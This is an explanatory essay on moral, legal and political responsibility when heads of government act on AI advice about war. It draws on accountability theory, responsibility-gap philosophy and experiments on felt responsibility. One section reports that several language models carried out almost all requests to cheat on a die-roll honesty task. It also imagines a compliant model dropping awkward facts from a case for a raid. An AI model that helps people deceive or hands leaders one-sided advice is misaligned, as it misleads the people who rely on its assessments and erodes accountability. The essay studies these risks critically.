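# Accountability and blame when leaders act on AI advice

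## What leaders answer for, and where an AI adviser enters a crisis decision

In a crisis, presidents, ministers and military commanders read intelligence assessments and listen to generals and diplomats, then give or withhold an order for which they, more than their advisers, must answer. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, now supply some of that advice. An AI adviser is a language model, or a system built on one, whose assessments or recommendations a person uses while keeping the authority to decide. It is one kind of decision-support system, which is software that gives decision-makers information, predictions or recommendations.

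Because a human keeps the authority, an identifiable person makes every such decision. The dispute is about how much blame that person should bear when the advice was bad, whether they can shift some of it onto the software, and whether outsiders can learn enough to judge. Few researchers have been able to observe heads of government directly. Most of the evidence comes from studies of laboratory volunteers, civilian officials and military targeting, and it only partly applies to a president's decision about war.

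### An actor and a forum

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article by Mark Bovens on public bodies in the European Union, defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the explanation and judge it, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a legislature, a court, an auditor, an inquiry or, at election time, the voters. This definition is narrower than the loose use of "accountability" for almost anything good about government.

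For Bovens, accountability requires that the actor could face consequences. These need not occur, and they can be as informal as a ruined reputation, but if none are possible, the actor is only providing information. Openness alone is therefore not accountability. A president who posted an entire conversation with a chatbot online would be open about it, but would not be accountable until a body with standing could ask why the president had followed the advice. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, which breaks the relation into much the same steps, quotes the political scientist Olsen on the work that body must do before it can judge, which begins with "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility".

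Leaders answer to several forums at once, and each applies its own test. After a strike on a foreign ship, a court would ask whether the order was lawful, an inspector general whether officials followed procedure, and a legislature whether the order was wise. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. Its counterpart is the problem of many hands, in which so many people handle a policy that outsiders cannot tell who contributed what.

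Bovens describes four ways a forum can deal with the problem of many hands. It can hold the whole organisation to account, hold the person at the top responsible for everyone below, pick any member of a small collective such as a cabinet, or judge each official by what that official did. An AI adviser barely changes the top-down method, since a minister who answers for a thousand civil servants can answer for their software too. Bovens argues that judging people by their own contribution is morally more adequate, but an AI adviser makes this harder because the forum has to work out how much of the decision came from the leader, the staff and a program that holds no office.

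### One strike, several kinds of responsibility

Suppose a president learns at two in the morning that a neighbour's warships are closing on a disputed island. The president describes the situation to an AI adviser, which rates a landing before dawn as highly likely and recommends striking the lead ship. The president orders the strike and forty sailors die, but the ships were in fact searching for a sunken ferry.

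Something is causally responsible for an outcome if it made a difference to it. The order did, and so did the model's answer, the radar picture that answer was based on, and perhaps the foreign admiral's decision to sail at night without notifying anyone. Software can be a cause in this sense, as fog can, but being a cause is not enough to make something blameworthy.

Moral responsibility concerns whether a person deserves blame. The usual conditions are that the person had some control over what happened and knew, or should have known, what they were doing. The president had control, but it is much less clear whether the president should have known better. That depends on what a careful leader would have checked in the time available.

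Legal responsibility depends on a rule that a court or tribunal can apply, and it doesn't always match moral blame. A state may owe reparation for a strike even if no official did wrong in ordering it, and an official may behave shamefully without breaking any law. Political responsibility comes with the office. Under the British system of ministerial responsibility, which Bovens gives as the model of top-down accountability, a minister may have to resign over a failure they neither caused nor could have prevented. So the president in the story is politically responsible for the forty deaths, whatever anyone concludes about the AI model.

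The same night can also go wrong in ways that people easily confuse. One is diffusion of responsibility, the weakening of each person's felt or assigned responsibility when others share in a decision. Perhaps the president, the defence minister and the intelligence chief each felt, as the order went out, that the others and the machine had more or less settled the matter, though none of them needed to intend this. Another is blame-shifting, which is deliberate. The president might tell reporters the next morning that the system got it wrong, even while privately feeling fully responsible for the order.

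A responsibility gap occurs when it seems that someone should answer for a harm, but no one meets the conditions for being held responsible. For example, there might be a gap if the model's error led to forty deaths even though the president checked everything a careful leader would have checked, the officers followed sound procedures, and the model's developers could not have foreseen the error. An experiment can detect diffusion of responsibility and a transcript can show blame-shifting, but only an argument about what people deserve can establish a gap. Philosophers disagree about whether real cases ever fit the description.

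In *Computer says, “war”*, the introduction to a collection of research on AI and decisions to go to war, Erskine and Miller (2026) warn that users who mistake a model for a reasoning agent may imagine that it can bear responsibility itself. Leaders would then seem free of moral responsibility, to others or to themselves. Erskine and Miller call this attribution of responsibility to the model mistaken and "perhaps wishful".

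### Three routes to the leader's desk

How much a leader can fairly be blamed for acting on bad advice depends partly on what the leader knew about its source. That knowledge depends on the technology and on how the text reached the leader.

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text to estimate which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. To answer a question, the program picks a piece according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The choice is usually partly random, and the probabilities change with the wording of the question, so a leader who asks twice can get two different answers. A fluent answer can also be false, because the program follows what is likely in text, which is often but not always what is true.

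Erskine and Miller go further, arguing that models always make things up and that the result sometimes happens to match reality. That is a useful warning about how models work, but a poor guide to how often they err. Developers also train models towards correct answers and connect them to search engines and documents, and current models get many hard questions right. For a reader in a hurry, this accuracy may be more dangerous than frequent errors, because someone whose adviser is nearly always right gets little practice in catching its mistakes.

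AI advice enters a decision most visibly when the leader asks the model a question directly and reads or hears the answer. The leader then knows that a model produced the advice and cannot later claim not to have known this. The leader will probably not know what instructions the operating company has given the model, or how it would have answered a slightly different question. Keren Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?*, sees a real risk that AI will amplify leaders' biases by returning their own assumptions "with the authority of objective analysis". This is an opinion article and a forecast, but the mechanism it describes requires no unusual conditions. The leader chooses the question, and a president who asks how gladly a foreign population would greet an intervention has already narrowed the range of answers.

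On the staff route, an aide uses a model to summarise cables or draft a paper, edits the result and sends it up. The leader reads it under the aide's or the department's name. Unless somebody discloses the model's role, the leader cannot tell whether it corrected the grammar or chose the three options on the page, and the choice of options often largely determines the decision. It also matters who built the model. Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) point out in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* that an assistant built by a defence ministry might recommend different courses of action from one built elsewhere, and that the best-funded agencies are likely to build the strongest systems. A leader could therefore hear more of the defence ministry's view without knowing it.

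The longest route runs through intelligence. An analyst asks a model to translate, sort or interpret some material. An analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific did this with a Chinese ship's manifest, according to CNN reporting relayed in Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026). The output goes into a report, other offices merge that report with their own, and the leader may end up seeing a single sentence. The leader is likely to know less about the model on this route than on the other two. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, and Erskine and Miller expect many of them to run their own systems, so a president might receive competing AI-generated assessments or a blend of several. Two agencies that use the same model on the same material could also make the same error, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

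Ignorance of this kind may partly excuse a leader, but it excuses less if the leader runs an office where nobody has to disclose such things.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it enough, can occur at every point along these routes. Relying on a good instrument is not automation bias if people check it adequately. The island president's staff would show automation bias if they had a distress call from the ferry on file but nobody looked because the model's answer seemed complete. This can happen even when a person makes the decision and no step is formally automated.

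It is uncertain whether senior officials would defer in this way. Chivvis and Kavanagh put a related question to a group of technology and regional experts in an exercise about a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. When offered a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military options and explain their likely consequences, the experts immediately wanted to know how it worked and why it recommended what it did, and to weigh its output against the views of the human experts at the table. Yet one participant compared having an AI at a national security meeting to having Henry Kissinger there, and Chivvis and Kavanagh thought it plausible that an analyst would hesitate to contradict a system with a reputation for knowing everything.

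The exercise is modest evidence. The assistant was imaginary, no lives were at stake, and technology specialists are especially likely to ask how a system works. More important, everyone in the room knew that the AI was there. The experts' scepticism offers some reassurance about advice labelled as AI-generated, but none about an unlabelled AI-written paragraph in a staff paper.

### From the battlefield to the war room

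Most public argument about military AI concerns its use in wars already under way, in weapons that act with some autonomy and software that recommends targets. Erskine and Miller want more attention for the resort to force, a state's earlier decision to begin using armed force. International humanitarian law regulates how states fight, while the United Nations Charter prohibits the resort to force with a few exceptions. AI could enter the decision to use force in two ways. An automated defence, such as an underwater vehicle or a system that answers cyberattacks, could in effect start a conflict before any human chose to. Or a decision-support system, such as an AI adviser, could inform the humans who still make the choice.

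The distinction also limits how far evidence from targeting applies to decisions on war. Targeting officers make many similar decisions, under written rules and with commanders above them, whereas a head of government rarely decides on war, does so in secret with a handful of colleagues, and faces voters afterwards. Erskine and Miller argue that battlefield risks, above all deference to machine output, will also appear in the war room and could do more harm there. That seems likely, since people in both settings have the same tendency to defer to machines, but it is an extrapolation from targeting.

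Governments have come closest to a common position on nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of any decision to use them, and the United States promises in its planning guidance to keep a human "in the loop", meaning that a person must act before anything happens. For accountability, these commitments settle who gives the order, but not how much of what that person believes came from a model. Erskine and Miller fear that leaders could be reduced to endorsing outputs they can neither understand nor check.

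By late 2026 officials clearly have access to the tools. Erskine and Miller record that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each made agreements in late 2024 that opened their models to American defence or national security work, and that in 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform with a version of Google's Gemini. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum directing national security agencies to adopt AI faster and revoking some of the previous administration's restrictions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Dmytro Syzov (2026), writing in Ukrainian for InternetUA, reports that the Pentagon's head of AI said in the same month that US forces had used a government version of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, in striking targets during the war with Iran.

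The public record is much thinner on the decision to use force itself. In January 2026 Erskine and Miller still called their expectation that AI would increasingly influence such decisions speculative. They nevertheless thought this growing influence inevitable, and noted that AI already contributed indirectly through intelligence work. On 1 October that year, *TIME* magazine reported that Trump had spent hours questioning Grok during an Oval Office meeting with Musk in December 2025. One question was how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Bot Mutiny's *Trump Quizzed Grok on Maduro Capture Reaction, TIME Reports* (2026) says that Grok described Maduro as a repressive and deeply unpopular dictator whose fall many Venezuelans would probably celebrate. Trump ordered the capture in January 2026, and celebrations broke out. Officials told *TIME*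 that he came away thinking Grok ingenious.

If the account is right, a head of government took the direct route shortly before using force. But the account relies on anonymous officials, and *TIME*'s report included no response about the exchange from the White House, Musk or xAI. The reported facts are not enough to settle the question in the headline of Euronews' *Did Trump order Maduro’s kidnapping based on Grok’s advice?* (2026). Trump was already ordering strikes on Venezuelan boats when the conversation took place, and nobody has shown that the chatbot's answer changed what he did. The celebrations do not prove that the advice was sound either, because a forecast of public joy can be correct even if the raid was unlawful or unwise.

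On 29 October Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House judiciary and oversight committees, wrote to Trump to request a closed-door briefing on the use of chatbots in the White House (Wilkinson, 2026, *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*). They asked about contracts, security safeguards and the retention of prompts and responses, and cited the Chinese ship and an American strike on an Iranian school as further cases of misuse. They also warned that answers from a privately controlled chatbot could be inaccurate or manipulated (AFP, 2026, *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?*). In Bovens's terms, they were acting as a forum of sorts and asking for the first step, an explanation, but as members of the minority party they had no power to compel one.

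Other uses remain forecasts. Chivvis and Kavanagh imagined an AI system with a virtual chair at the National Security Council, and Erskine and Miller imagined a leader who must weigh rival machine assessments while contemplating nuclear use. No public report describes either. It is harder to know how often the papers leaders already read contain AI-written text, because when those papers come through staff or intelligence channels, the leader may not know either.

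## Whether AI advice leaves a gap in moral responsibility

Philosophers first described responsibility gaps for machines that act by themselves. Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) discusses a Mars rover that steers itself into a hole, a lift system that strands an executive on the 34th floor, and a robot dog that learns to gallop and injures a child. Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) makes a similar argument about autonomous weapons. The argument may fail for AI advice even if it works for weapons, because an AI adviser only supplies an assessment and a leader decides what to do with it.

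### The argument for a gap

Put together, the reasoning of Matthias and Sparrow runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is morally responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and knew, or should have known, the relevant facts.
2. When a learning system causes the harm, its makers and users lack that control and knowledge.
3. The system cannot be morally responsible either.
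4. So nobody is morally responsible for some of the harms that learning systems cause.

Matthias supports the second premise with the example of an operating manual, which tells the operator how the machine will behave and so gives the operator control and therefore responsibility. If someone burns down their house while using a candle normally, they are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Nobody can write such a manual for a neural network, because its makers train it on examples instead of writing its rules. What it has learned is spread over many numbers that they cannot read directly, so they can only give it test cases and watch what it does. Some systems also keep learning while in use, so earlier test results may no longer apply.

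The third premise is the easiest to accept for an AI adviser. *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, by Oimann and Tollon, describes Sparrow's view that a responsible machine would need internal states as complex as a person's, and would have to express them in ways that made moral demands on us. Sparrow thinks a weapon could fall far short of this standard and still be autonomous enough to excuse its designers and commanders. A chatbot can write a moving apology for forty dead sailors, but it holds no office and has no reputation of its own to protect.

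### When a person still decides

The second premise is much weaker for AI advice, because the president who ordered the island strike could have asked for the radar data or telephoned the other government first. Johannes Himmelreich argues, in Oimann and Tollon's summary, that even with autonomous weapons, a commander who has no control over a particular harm still controls the risk of it. A leader with an AI adviser has more control than this commander, because the leader can reject the recommendation after seeing it.

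Knowledge is the harder condition to meet, and Matthias gives a reason to doubt that adequate checking is always possible. His example closest to an AI adviser is a program that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images. Hospitals would use the program precisely where no expert is available to verify its diagnoses, and if every machine could have an expert, nobody would need the machine. Matthias adds that supervision also fails when a machine has information its operator lacks, or works too fast for anyone to follow.

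Heads of government usually have more resources than a rural clinic, including intelligence agencies and regional specialists, and many crises last for weeks. Their position is closer to the clinic's when a missile warning leaves a few minutes to respond, or when a model has processed more intercepted messages than any staff could read. In such cases a leader can check some of the facts behind a conclusion but not the whole conclusion. The leader's excuse is then a lack of time or evidence, and has little to do with whether the software learns.

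### Advice that looks wrong and may be right

Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, argues that a human who makes a decision is not necessarily responsible for it. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. One of its winning moves astonished expert commentators, and AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. Simpson expects military decision-support systems to make similar recommendations, which will look wasteful or dangerous to an experienced officer but will sometimes be brilliant. For example, a system might propose sending a tank into a town where an army would normally send infantry.

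A commander cannot judge this recommendation by the accepted principles of warfare, because it counts as bad under them. The commander can only ask how reliable the system has been in general, and establishing that is mainly the job of the people who tested and authorised it. Simpson concludes that a commander who uses the system as instructed is not to blame if things go badly, and that responsibility moves to the officials and institutions that authorised and regulate it. Simpson applies this to unsurprising recommendations too, and accepts the awkward consequence that the commander deserves no praise for a victory.

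Simpson holds that some person or institution is always responsible, so there is not quite a responsibility gap. But on this view, there may be nobody to blame if the expected good of using the system justified the risk to innocent people. Simpson also thinks commanders have a duty to follow a system known to serve their objective better at less risk to their own people and to civilians.

Much of this does not apply to a president deciding on war. A later version of AlphaGo learned by playing itself 4.9 million times, whereas no leader has a comparable record of wars on which to judge an adviser. A commander also receives an objective from above, while a head of government must decide whether the objective is worth a war. A system can't fulfil that duty by finding the most efficient plan. And if blame moves from the user to those who authorised the system, some of it may return to a president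 who pressed national security agencies to adopt AI, as President Trump did in June 2026.

Simpson's argument is stronger on narrow questions. If engineers have tested a system on thousands of radar tracks, a president who believes its report of a missile has a fairly good excuse when the object turns out to be a weather balloon. The same president has a much poorer excuse for believing a chatbot about how a foreign population will respond to an invasion.

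### Blameworthy or blameless

Many philosophers deny that there is a gap, and a simple argument supports them in the case of advice. A leader who was careless in consulting the model and following it is to blame. If the leader was careful, the deaths are a tragedy for which nobody deserves blame, so there is no gap. Matthias accepts this reasoning for ordinary machines. When a technician on Earth loses a remotely controlled rover in a Martian sandstorm, nobody is at fault and society bears the cost. It isn't obvious why a model's unforeseeable error should be treated differently.

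According to Oimann and Tollon, John Danaher predicts a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for harm caused by a machine but can find no suitable target. Steven Kraaijeveld replies that this desire is a poor guide to who deserves blame. This seems right, but the desire could still lead the public to blame a junior officer who had little control over the system. That officer's position is known as the moral crumple zone.

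The choice between careless and careful also leaves out the common case of a leader who was slightly careless. Suppose the island president skipped one telephone call that a careful leader would probably have made. The president deserves some blame, but criticism of a missed call seems small beside forty deaths. This mismatch is much older than AI. For example, two drivers may glance away from the road for equally long, but only one hits a child. AI advice could make the mismatch more common if an answer that looks complete makes the extra call seem unnecessary.

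Some of the disagreement is about what responsibility is. Oimann and Tollon trace it to a 1962 essay by the philosopher Peter Strawson. Before Strawson, philosophers commonly assumed that facts about a person, such as whether they had control, settle whether they are responsible, and that our blame should follow those facts. Strawson gave priority to our practices, including the resentment and gratitude we feel towards one another. Oimann and Tollon found no one who sided with Strawson and also believed that technology creates a responsibility gap. Daniel Tigard, who sides with Strawson, thinks our practices are flexible enough to accommodate new machines.

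This would matter if public attitudes changed, for example if voters began to forgive any decision that followed a machine's recommendation. On the older view, they could be mistaken about the leader's responsibility. A follower of Strawson could also criticise them, but would have to show that forgiveness was not a fitting response. On either view, a survey of whom people blame cannot by itself prove that nobody deserves blame.

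### Many hands and a convenient scapegoat

Even when there is no gap, outsiders may be unable to identify who is responsible because so many people contributed, a difficulty known as the problem of many hands. The political theorist Dennis Thompson analysed it in a 1980 article on public officials and, like Bovens, favoured judging each official individually. An AI adviser adds more contributors, including engineers who have never met the leader. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* makes the general point that responsibility for a failure is harder to ascribe in more complex systems.

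Suppose an engineer knew that the island president's model often mistook rescue operations for attacks, and recorded this in a technical note. The official who installed the model never passed the note on, an aide deleted the word "possibly" from the summary, and the president asked no questions. Too many people are responsible here, rather than too few. Each person's share of the blame doesn't have to shrink as the number of people grows. If two people push a car over a cliff together, each can be fully to blame.

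Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 article *Accountability in a Computerized Society* lists many hands as one of four barriers to accountability. The others are treating software bugs as inevitable, owning software while disclaiming liability for it, and using the computer as a scapegoat. Blaming a computer can sound reasonable because computers do work that people used to do and stand between a person's action and its result. An audience that accepts this explanation may stop looking for the person responsible.

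Language models probably make better scapegoats than the software of 1996, because their output includes reasons and is written in the first person. But scapegoating is evidence against a responsibility gap more than for one, because it draws blame away from somebody who deserves it, and a gap exists only when nobody does.

### Misplaced responsibility before a war

Nissenbaum's scapegoat appears after something has gone wrong, whereas Erskine is concerned with what happens beforehand. In *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, a set of policy recommendations funded by the Australian government, Erskine describes a "risk of misplaced responsibility", the danger that leaders will imagine a system can bear responsibility in their place.

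The argument starts from the claim that people who receive fluent, confident answers from a program can easily begin to treat it as an agent with a will of its own. The engineer Mary Cummings has used the term "moral buffer" for the distance that automation can put between people and their actions. A leader who sees the system this way may feel that it shares the duty to avoid an unjust war and the blame for starting one. But the system cannot take on any of that duty because, as Erskine argues, it lacks understanding, self-reflection and judgement. If the leader stops carrying out part of the duty, nobody else does it. The leader may then check less and hesitate less, and force becomes easier to justify.

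Erskine adds a second danger, the "risk of predicted permissibility". Whether a state may go to war depends on several contested judgements, such as whether it has a just cause and whether peaceful options remain. A system that turns them into one prediction makes the answer look more certain than it is and hides other reasonable answers. The island president's model rated a landing as highly likely. That rating does not show that force was the last resort, but it could easily be read as permission to strike. Erskine expects both risks to make particular wars seem more permissible and, over time, to weaken the international norms that restrain states.

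This is an argument about how leaders could behave rather than an observation of how they do. The direction of the effect is also somewhat uncertain, since a leader who defers to a system that recommends waiting will wait. In the same collection, Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes argue that AI could help leaders in a nuclear crisis recognise that an adversary is acting out of fear, which could reduce the pressure to escalate. Erskine's conclusion is more plausible if a sense of responsibility mainly restrains leaders from using force. Most leaders are presumably more reluctant to order deaths than to delay an order, so a weaker sense of responsibility would tend to favour force. But a leader might also strike for fear of being blamed for doing too little, and a weaker sense of responsibility could make that leader less likely to strike.

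Acting on AI advice does not reduce a leader's responsibility. Erskine recommends that governments state explicitly that a system's guidance "neither redirects nor dilutes" the responsibility of political and military leaders. Erskine also wants designers to avoid making these systems seem human and to build in reminders of their limits.

### Taking responsibility by declaring it

If a gap did exist, perhaps someone could close it by volunteering to take responsibility. In 2015, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a person of high enough military or political rank could accept responsibility in advance for whatever autonomous weapons do, as a condition of holding the post. They compared this to a patient accepting the known risks of surgery by consenting to it.

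The main objection is that blame requires fault. Declaring that they will take the blame can't make a volunteer blameworthy if they did nothing wrong, just as nobody becomes hateful by announcing that they deserve hatred, and it is unnecessary if they did, because they were already to blame. The same difficulty applies to punishment. Criminal law sometimes punishes people without proof of fault, but mostly for minor offences that carry little stigma, unlike killing innocent people.

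A more modest version avoids this objection. Before or after a harm occurs, a person can take on a duty to answer for it without accepting blame, much as a promise creates a new duty. They would then owe the victims an explanation, and perhaps an apology and a serious effort to prevent the harm from happening again. Only someone involved in building or using the system could meaningfully take on this duty, since a stranger would have little to explain. The weakness of this version is that nobody may volunteer unless the duty is part of someone's job.

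A head of government already bears political responsibility, so a declaration accepting responsibility adds little. It may even help a leader avoid questions, if they announce full responsibility and then refuse to explain anything. A declaration could add more if it came from someone less senior, for example if a company's chief engineer committed in advance to explaining the model's errors to an inquiry.

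### A body that answers for the machine

*The Prospect of Proxy Responsibility* (2024), a conference paper by Mitja Sienknecht, proposes a more organised solution. Since a machine cannot bear responsibility, Sienknecht looks for people who can bear it in the machine's place. The later article *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility* defines proxy responsibility as taking responsibility for decisions made by another actor or a synthetic agent that cannot be responsible for them. It proposes an AI oversight body within a state's process for deciding whether to use force. The body would create the conditions under which individuals can take responsibility, rather than holding all of it as a group.

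Sienknecht's policy brief in Erskine's collection proposes placing the body within the military's organisation, with strong links to the political, legal and economic systems. Its members would include experts in law, ethics and technology, people from civil society, developers, decision-makers, and integrators, who fit a developer's system into an organisation and whom outsiders often overlook. They would advise those deciding whether to resort to force. They would also answer for decisions that AI systems make or influence, drawing on technical, political and ethical knowledge that no single leader is likely to have.

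An oversight body that answered for an AI model would be an imperfect example of a proxy. *Proxy Responsibility* (Garcia-Godinez, 2026) analyses how one agent acts through another, as when a landlord sells a property through an estate agent. The landlord wants the sale and can instruct or dismiss the estate agent, whereas an AI model has not asked the oversight body to do anything. An AI adviser also makes no decisions, so the body would be answering for an assessment, much as an intelligence chief answers for an estimate that analysts wrote.

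That role makes sense if the members answer for their own work. They could test the model, find out where it fails and warn the leader, and we could blame them for doing this badly. But this is ordinary responsibility for their own conduct and doesn't require a proxy. If they also had to take the blame for an error that careful testing could not have revealed, they would be blamed without being at fault, like Champagne and Tonkens's volunteer. Because the body only advises, its members might take the blame for a strike they had argued against.

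The body could also become one more party to blame. A president could say that the experts had approved the system, and the experts could reply that they had approved it in general and had never seen the answer that led to the strike. Developers and decision-makers would sit on a body that assesses their own work, which would make it even harder for an outsider to tell who should have caught the error.

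The proposal is more convincing as a way of giving leaders knowledge they can't later deny having. If the body had warned the island president that the model often mistook rescue operations for attacks, the president's ignorance about the ferry would have been much harder to excuse.

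## Whether consulting a machine makes decision-makers feel less responsible

Erskine fears that leaders will imagine a machine shares their duty to avoid an unjust war. Psychologists have studied something similar in other people, measuring how responsible they feel for a decision after a machine has advised them. The feeling matters because it restrains people. *Only giving orders?*, an experimental study of command, describes feeling responsible as a core part of what makes people behave responsibly. How responsible people feel can also differ from how much they are to blame. A president may be fully to blame for a strike and feel untroubled, or feel terrible about a strike for which nobody could fairly blame them.

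The experiments suggest that people feel slightly less responsible when a machine advises them than when they decide alone. But they may feel more responsible working with a machine than with another person, because a person seems better able to share the blame.

### Asking people, and timing them

The simplest way to measure felt responsibility is to have participants rate it after a decision, on a scale from "not at all responsible" to "fully responsible". These ratings can be misleading because most people know that a decent person accepts responsibility, and can answer accordingly.

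A less direct method measures the sense of agency, which *Influence of voluntary action and outcome valence on the sense of agency* defines as the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, external events. A participant presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later, and estimates the gap between them. People tend to perceive a shorter gap when they chose to act. Psychologists call this temporal binding and treat it as a sign of agency. Few participants know what their estimates reveal, so they can't easily adjust them to look better. *The obedient mind and the volitional brain* describes earlier experiments in which binding weakened when someone ordered the participants to act.

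*The effect of military training on the sense of agency* used both methods. Participants gave another person a painful shock or withheld it, either by free choice or under orders. They estimated the interval after each action and rated their responsibility once for the whole episode. The interval estimates reflect a single movement and its immediate effect, while the ratings reflect what people think about their part in events. A president who approves a strike after a two-hour meeting presses no key, and the missiles land much later. Ratings are therefore more informative about such a decision, even though people can distort them.

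### Officers and drone operators

The most relevant ratings of responsibility come from 36 military cadets and officers in Brussels, who played drone operators in a study by Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*. Each scenario described the enemies present and the risks to allies, civilians and infrastructure. Participants had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack. In some rounds, an AI recommendation appeared after they had reviewed the scenario. They then saw the outcome and rated their responsibility from −100 to 100.

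The average responsibility rating was 75.2 without the AI and 69.1 with it. Having only 4 seconds also lowered the average, from 73.3 to 70.8. These changes are small on a 200-point scale, and participants with AI support still placed themselves near the "fully responsible" end. Salatino and colleagues report only one effect on the number of attacks, that of scenario type, so there is no sign that feeling less responsible made anyone more willing to strike.

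*Split-Second Decisions* reports a similar experiment in which some of the AI's suggestions were obviously wrong. Cadets and officers were more likely to make a bad choice when the AI recommended it, and they again felt less responsible when working with the AI. But they appeared to readjust their sense of responsibility when its recommendation was wrong. This is encouraging for obvious errors, but the island president received a plausible one, which gives a decision-maker much less reason to readjust.

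The amount of choice a machine leaves people also affects how responsible they feel. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 online participants oversee a delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each emergency had six possible actions, and a simulated AI let participants choose from all six, four, two or only one. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. Participants with only one action available felt less responsible than the others, but those with two felt about as responsible as those with six.

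Based on this evidence, a leader who picks from three options written by a model would probably still feel that the choice was theirs, while a leader given only one workable option might not. Participants with one available action could reject it, but they rarely did, and they felt less responsible than the other groups despite having this veto. This matters for the promise to keep a human "in the loop" for nuclear weapons, because a president who can only approve or decline a single recommendation has formal control but may not feel very responsible for the decision.

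Machine advice may also have no effect if people ignore it. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian trainee officers videos of a stranger approaching friendly troops and asked them to shoot or hold fire. Some videos had labels, made to look like the output of AI software, that identified objects, sometimes wrongly. The labels made no statistically significant difference to the decisions. However, the researchers had warned participants that labels could be wrong, and participants could see whether the stranger held a rifle or a camera. Machine advice about a foreign fleet would be harder for a president to ignore, because a president can't see the fleet.

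### Getting a machine to cheat

A much larger effect appears when people hand over a task. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) used a standard test of honesty. Participants watched a die roll in private ten times and reported the number each time. They earned as many US cents as the number they reported, so they could raise their pay by lying.

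About 95% of participants were honest when they reported the numbers themselves. Others had to let a machine report for them, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it:

| How the participant instructed the machine | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Stated which number to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of example reports to train it | about 50% |
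| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The first experiment had 597 participants. A second, with 801, made delegation optional, and the results among those who delegated were nearly the same.

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's discomfort with seeing themselves as dishonest. Turning a dial towards profit earns the same money as writing "if the die shows one, report six", but doesn't require stating the lie. The explanation fits the results well, though honesty rates measure what people did and are only indirect evidence of how guilty they felt.

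The machine itself may matter less than the vagueness of the instruction. When 390 further participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, there was no evidence that they asked for more cheating from machines than from human agents. Without added safeguards, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed 98% of the requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 obeyed 79%. Human agents were much more likely to refuse, even though obeying would have earned them money. Newer models have since replaced all four and may respond differently.

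Money-sharing experiments suggest the same. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, participants who involved an AI in dividing the money gave the recipient less, and those who considered the AI more responsible were more likely to involve it. People with more concern for others were also more likely to use it, which makes sense if they had more guilt to avoid, though some participants may just have found the AI a convenient way to keep the money.

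This effect should be weaker when people take advice than when they delegate. A participant who turned the dial towards profit never had to choose a false number, because the machine produced it out of sight. Someone who takes advice sees the recommendation and must then adopt it. The president who reads "strike the lead ship" still has to give the order, so there is little reason to expect a fall like the one from 95% to 15% among leaders with AI advisers.

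The experiments may apply better to an earlier moment, when the leader commissions the advice. Suppose a president asks a model for the most persuasive case for a raid. The president has set a goal and left the model to decide which awkward facts to omit, much like a participant turning the dial towards profit. A government lawyer given the same request might object, and the president would then have to insist or back down. With a compliant model, the president would not face that choice.

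### Trust among senior officers

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an experiment with unusually senior participants. In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, the group from which the military will draw its generals and admirals. The survey was a conjoint experiment, in which people judge invented cases whose features vary at random, so that a researcher can estimate how much each feature affects their judgments.

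The officers read about US Army forces adopting a new AI technology in a large war against a comparable enemy. Over nine rounds, the descriptions varied nine features, including the technology's purpose, precision and autonomy, the number of civilian deaths and the rules governing it. In each round, the officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to a 0-to-1 scale. Trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for moderately precise ones. Officers also trusted a system more if it gathered intelligence rather than carried out strikes, and if it was subject to human control and international regulation.

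This experiment measures trust, not responsibility. Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. An officer can trust a system and still feel wholly responsible for acting on it. Lushenko suggests that international regulation might help diffuse accountability for civilian deaths, but the ratings can't show whether the officers had this in mind. The scenario also described an army using technology during a war, which is different from a president receiving advice about starting one.

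### Whether a person dilutes responsibility more

Leaders also take advice from people, so a machine's effect needs comparing with a human adviser's. The two can be similarly persuasive. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human assistant. The cadets then faced a hypothetical choice between sacrificing soldiers and sacrificing civilians. Advice to minimise total deaths changed the answers of 49% of those with a robot and 48% of those with a human. Wolff likewise found in a doctoral dissertation that AI and human advice swayed moral choices to a similar extent.

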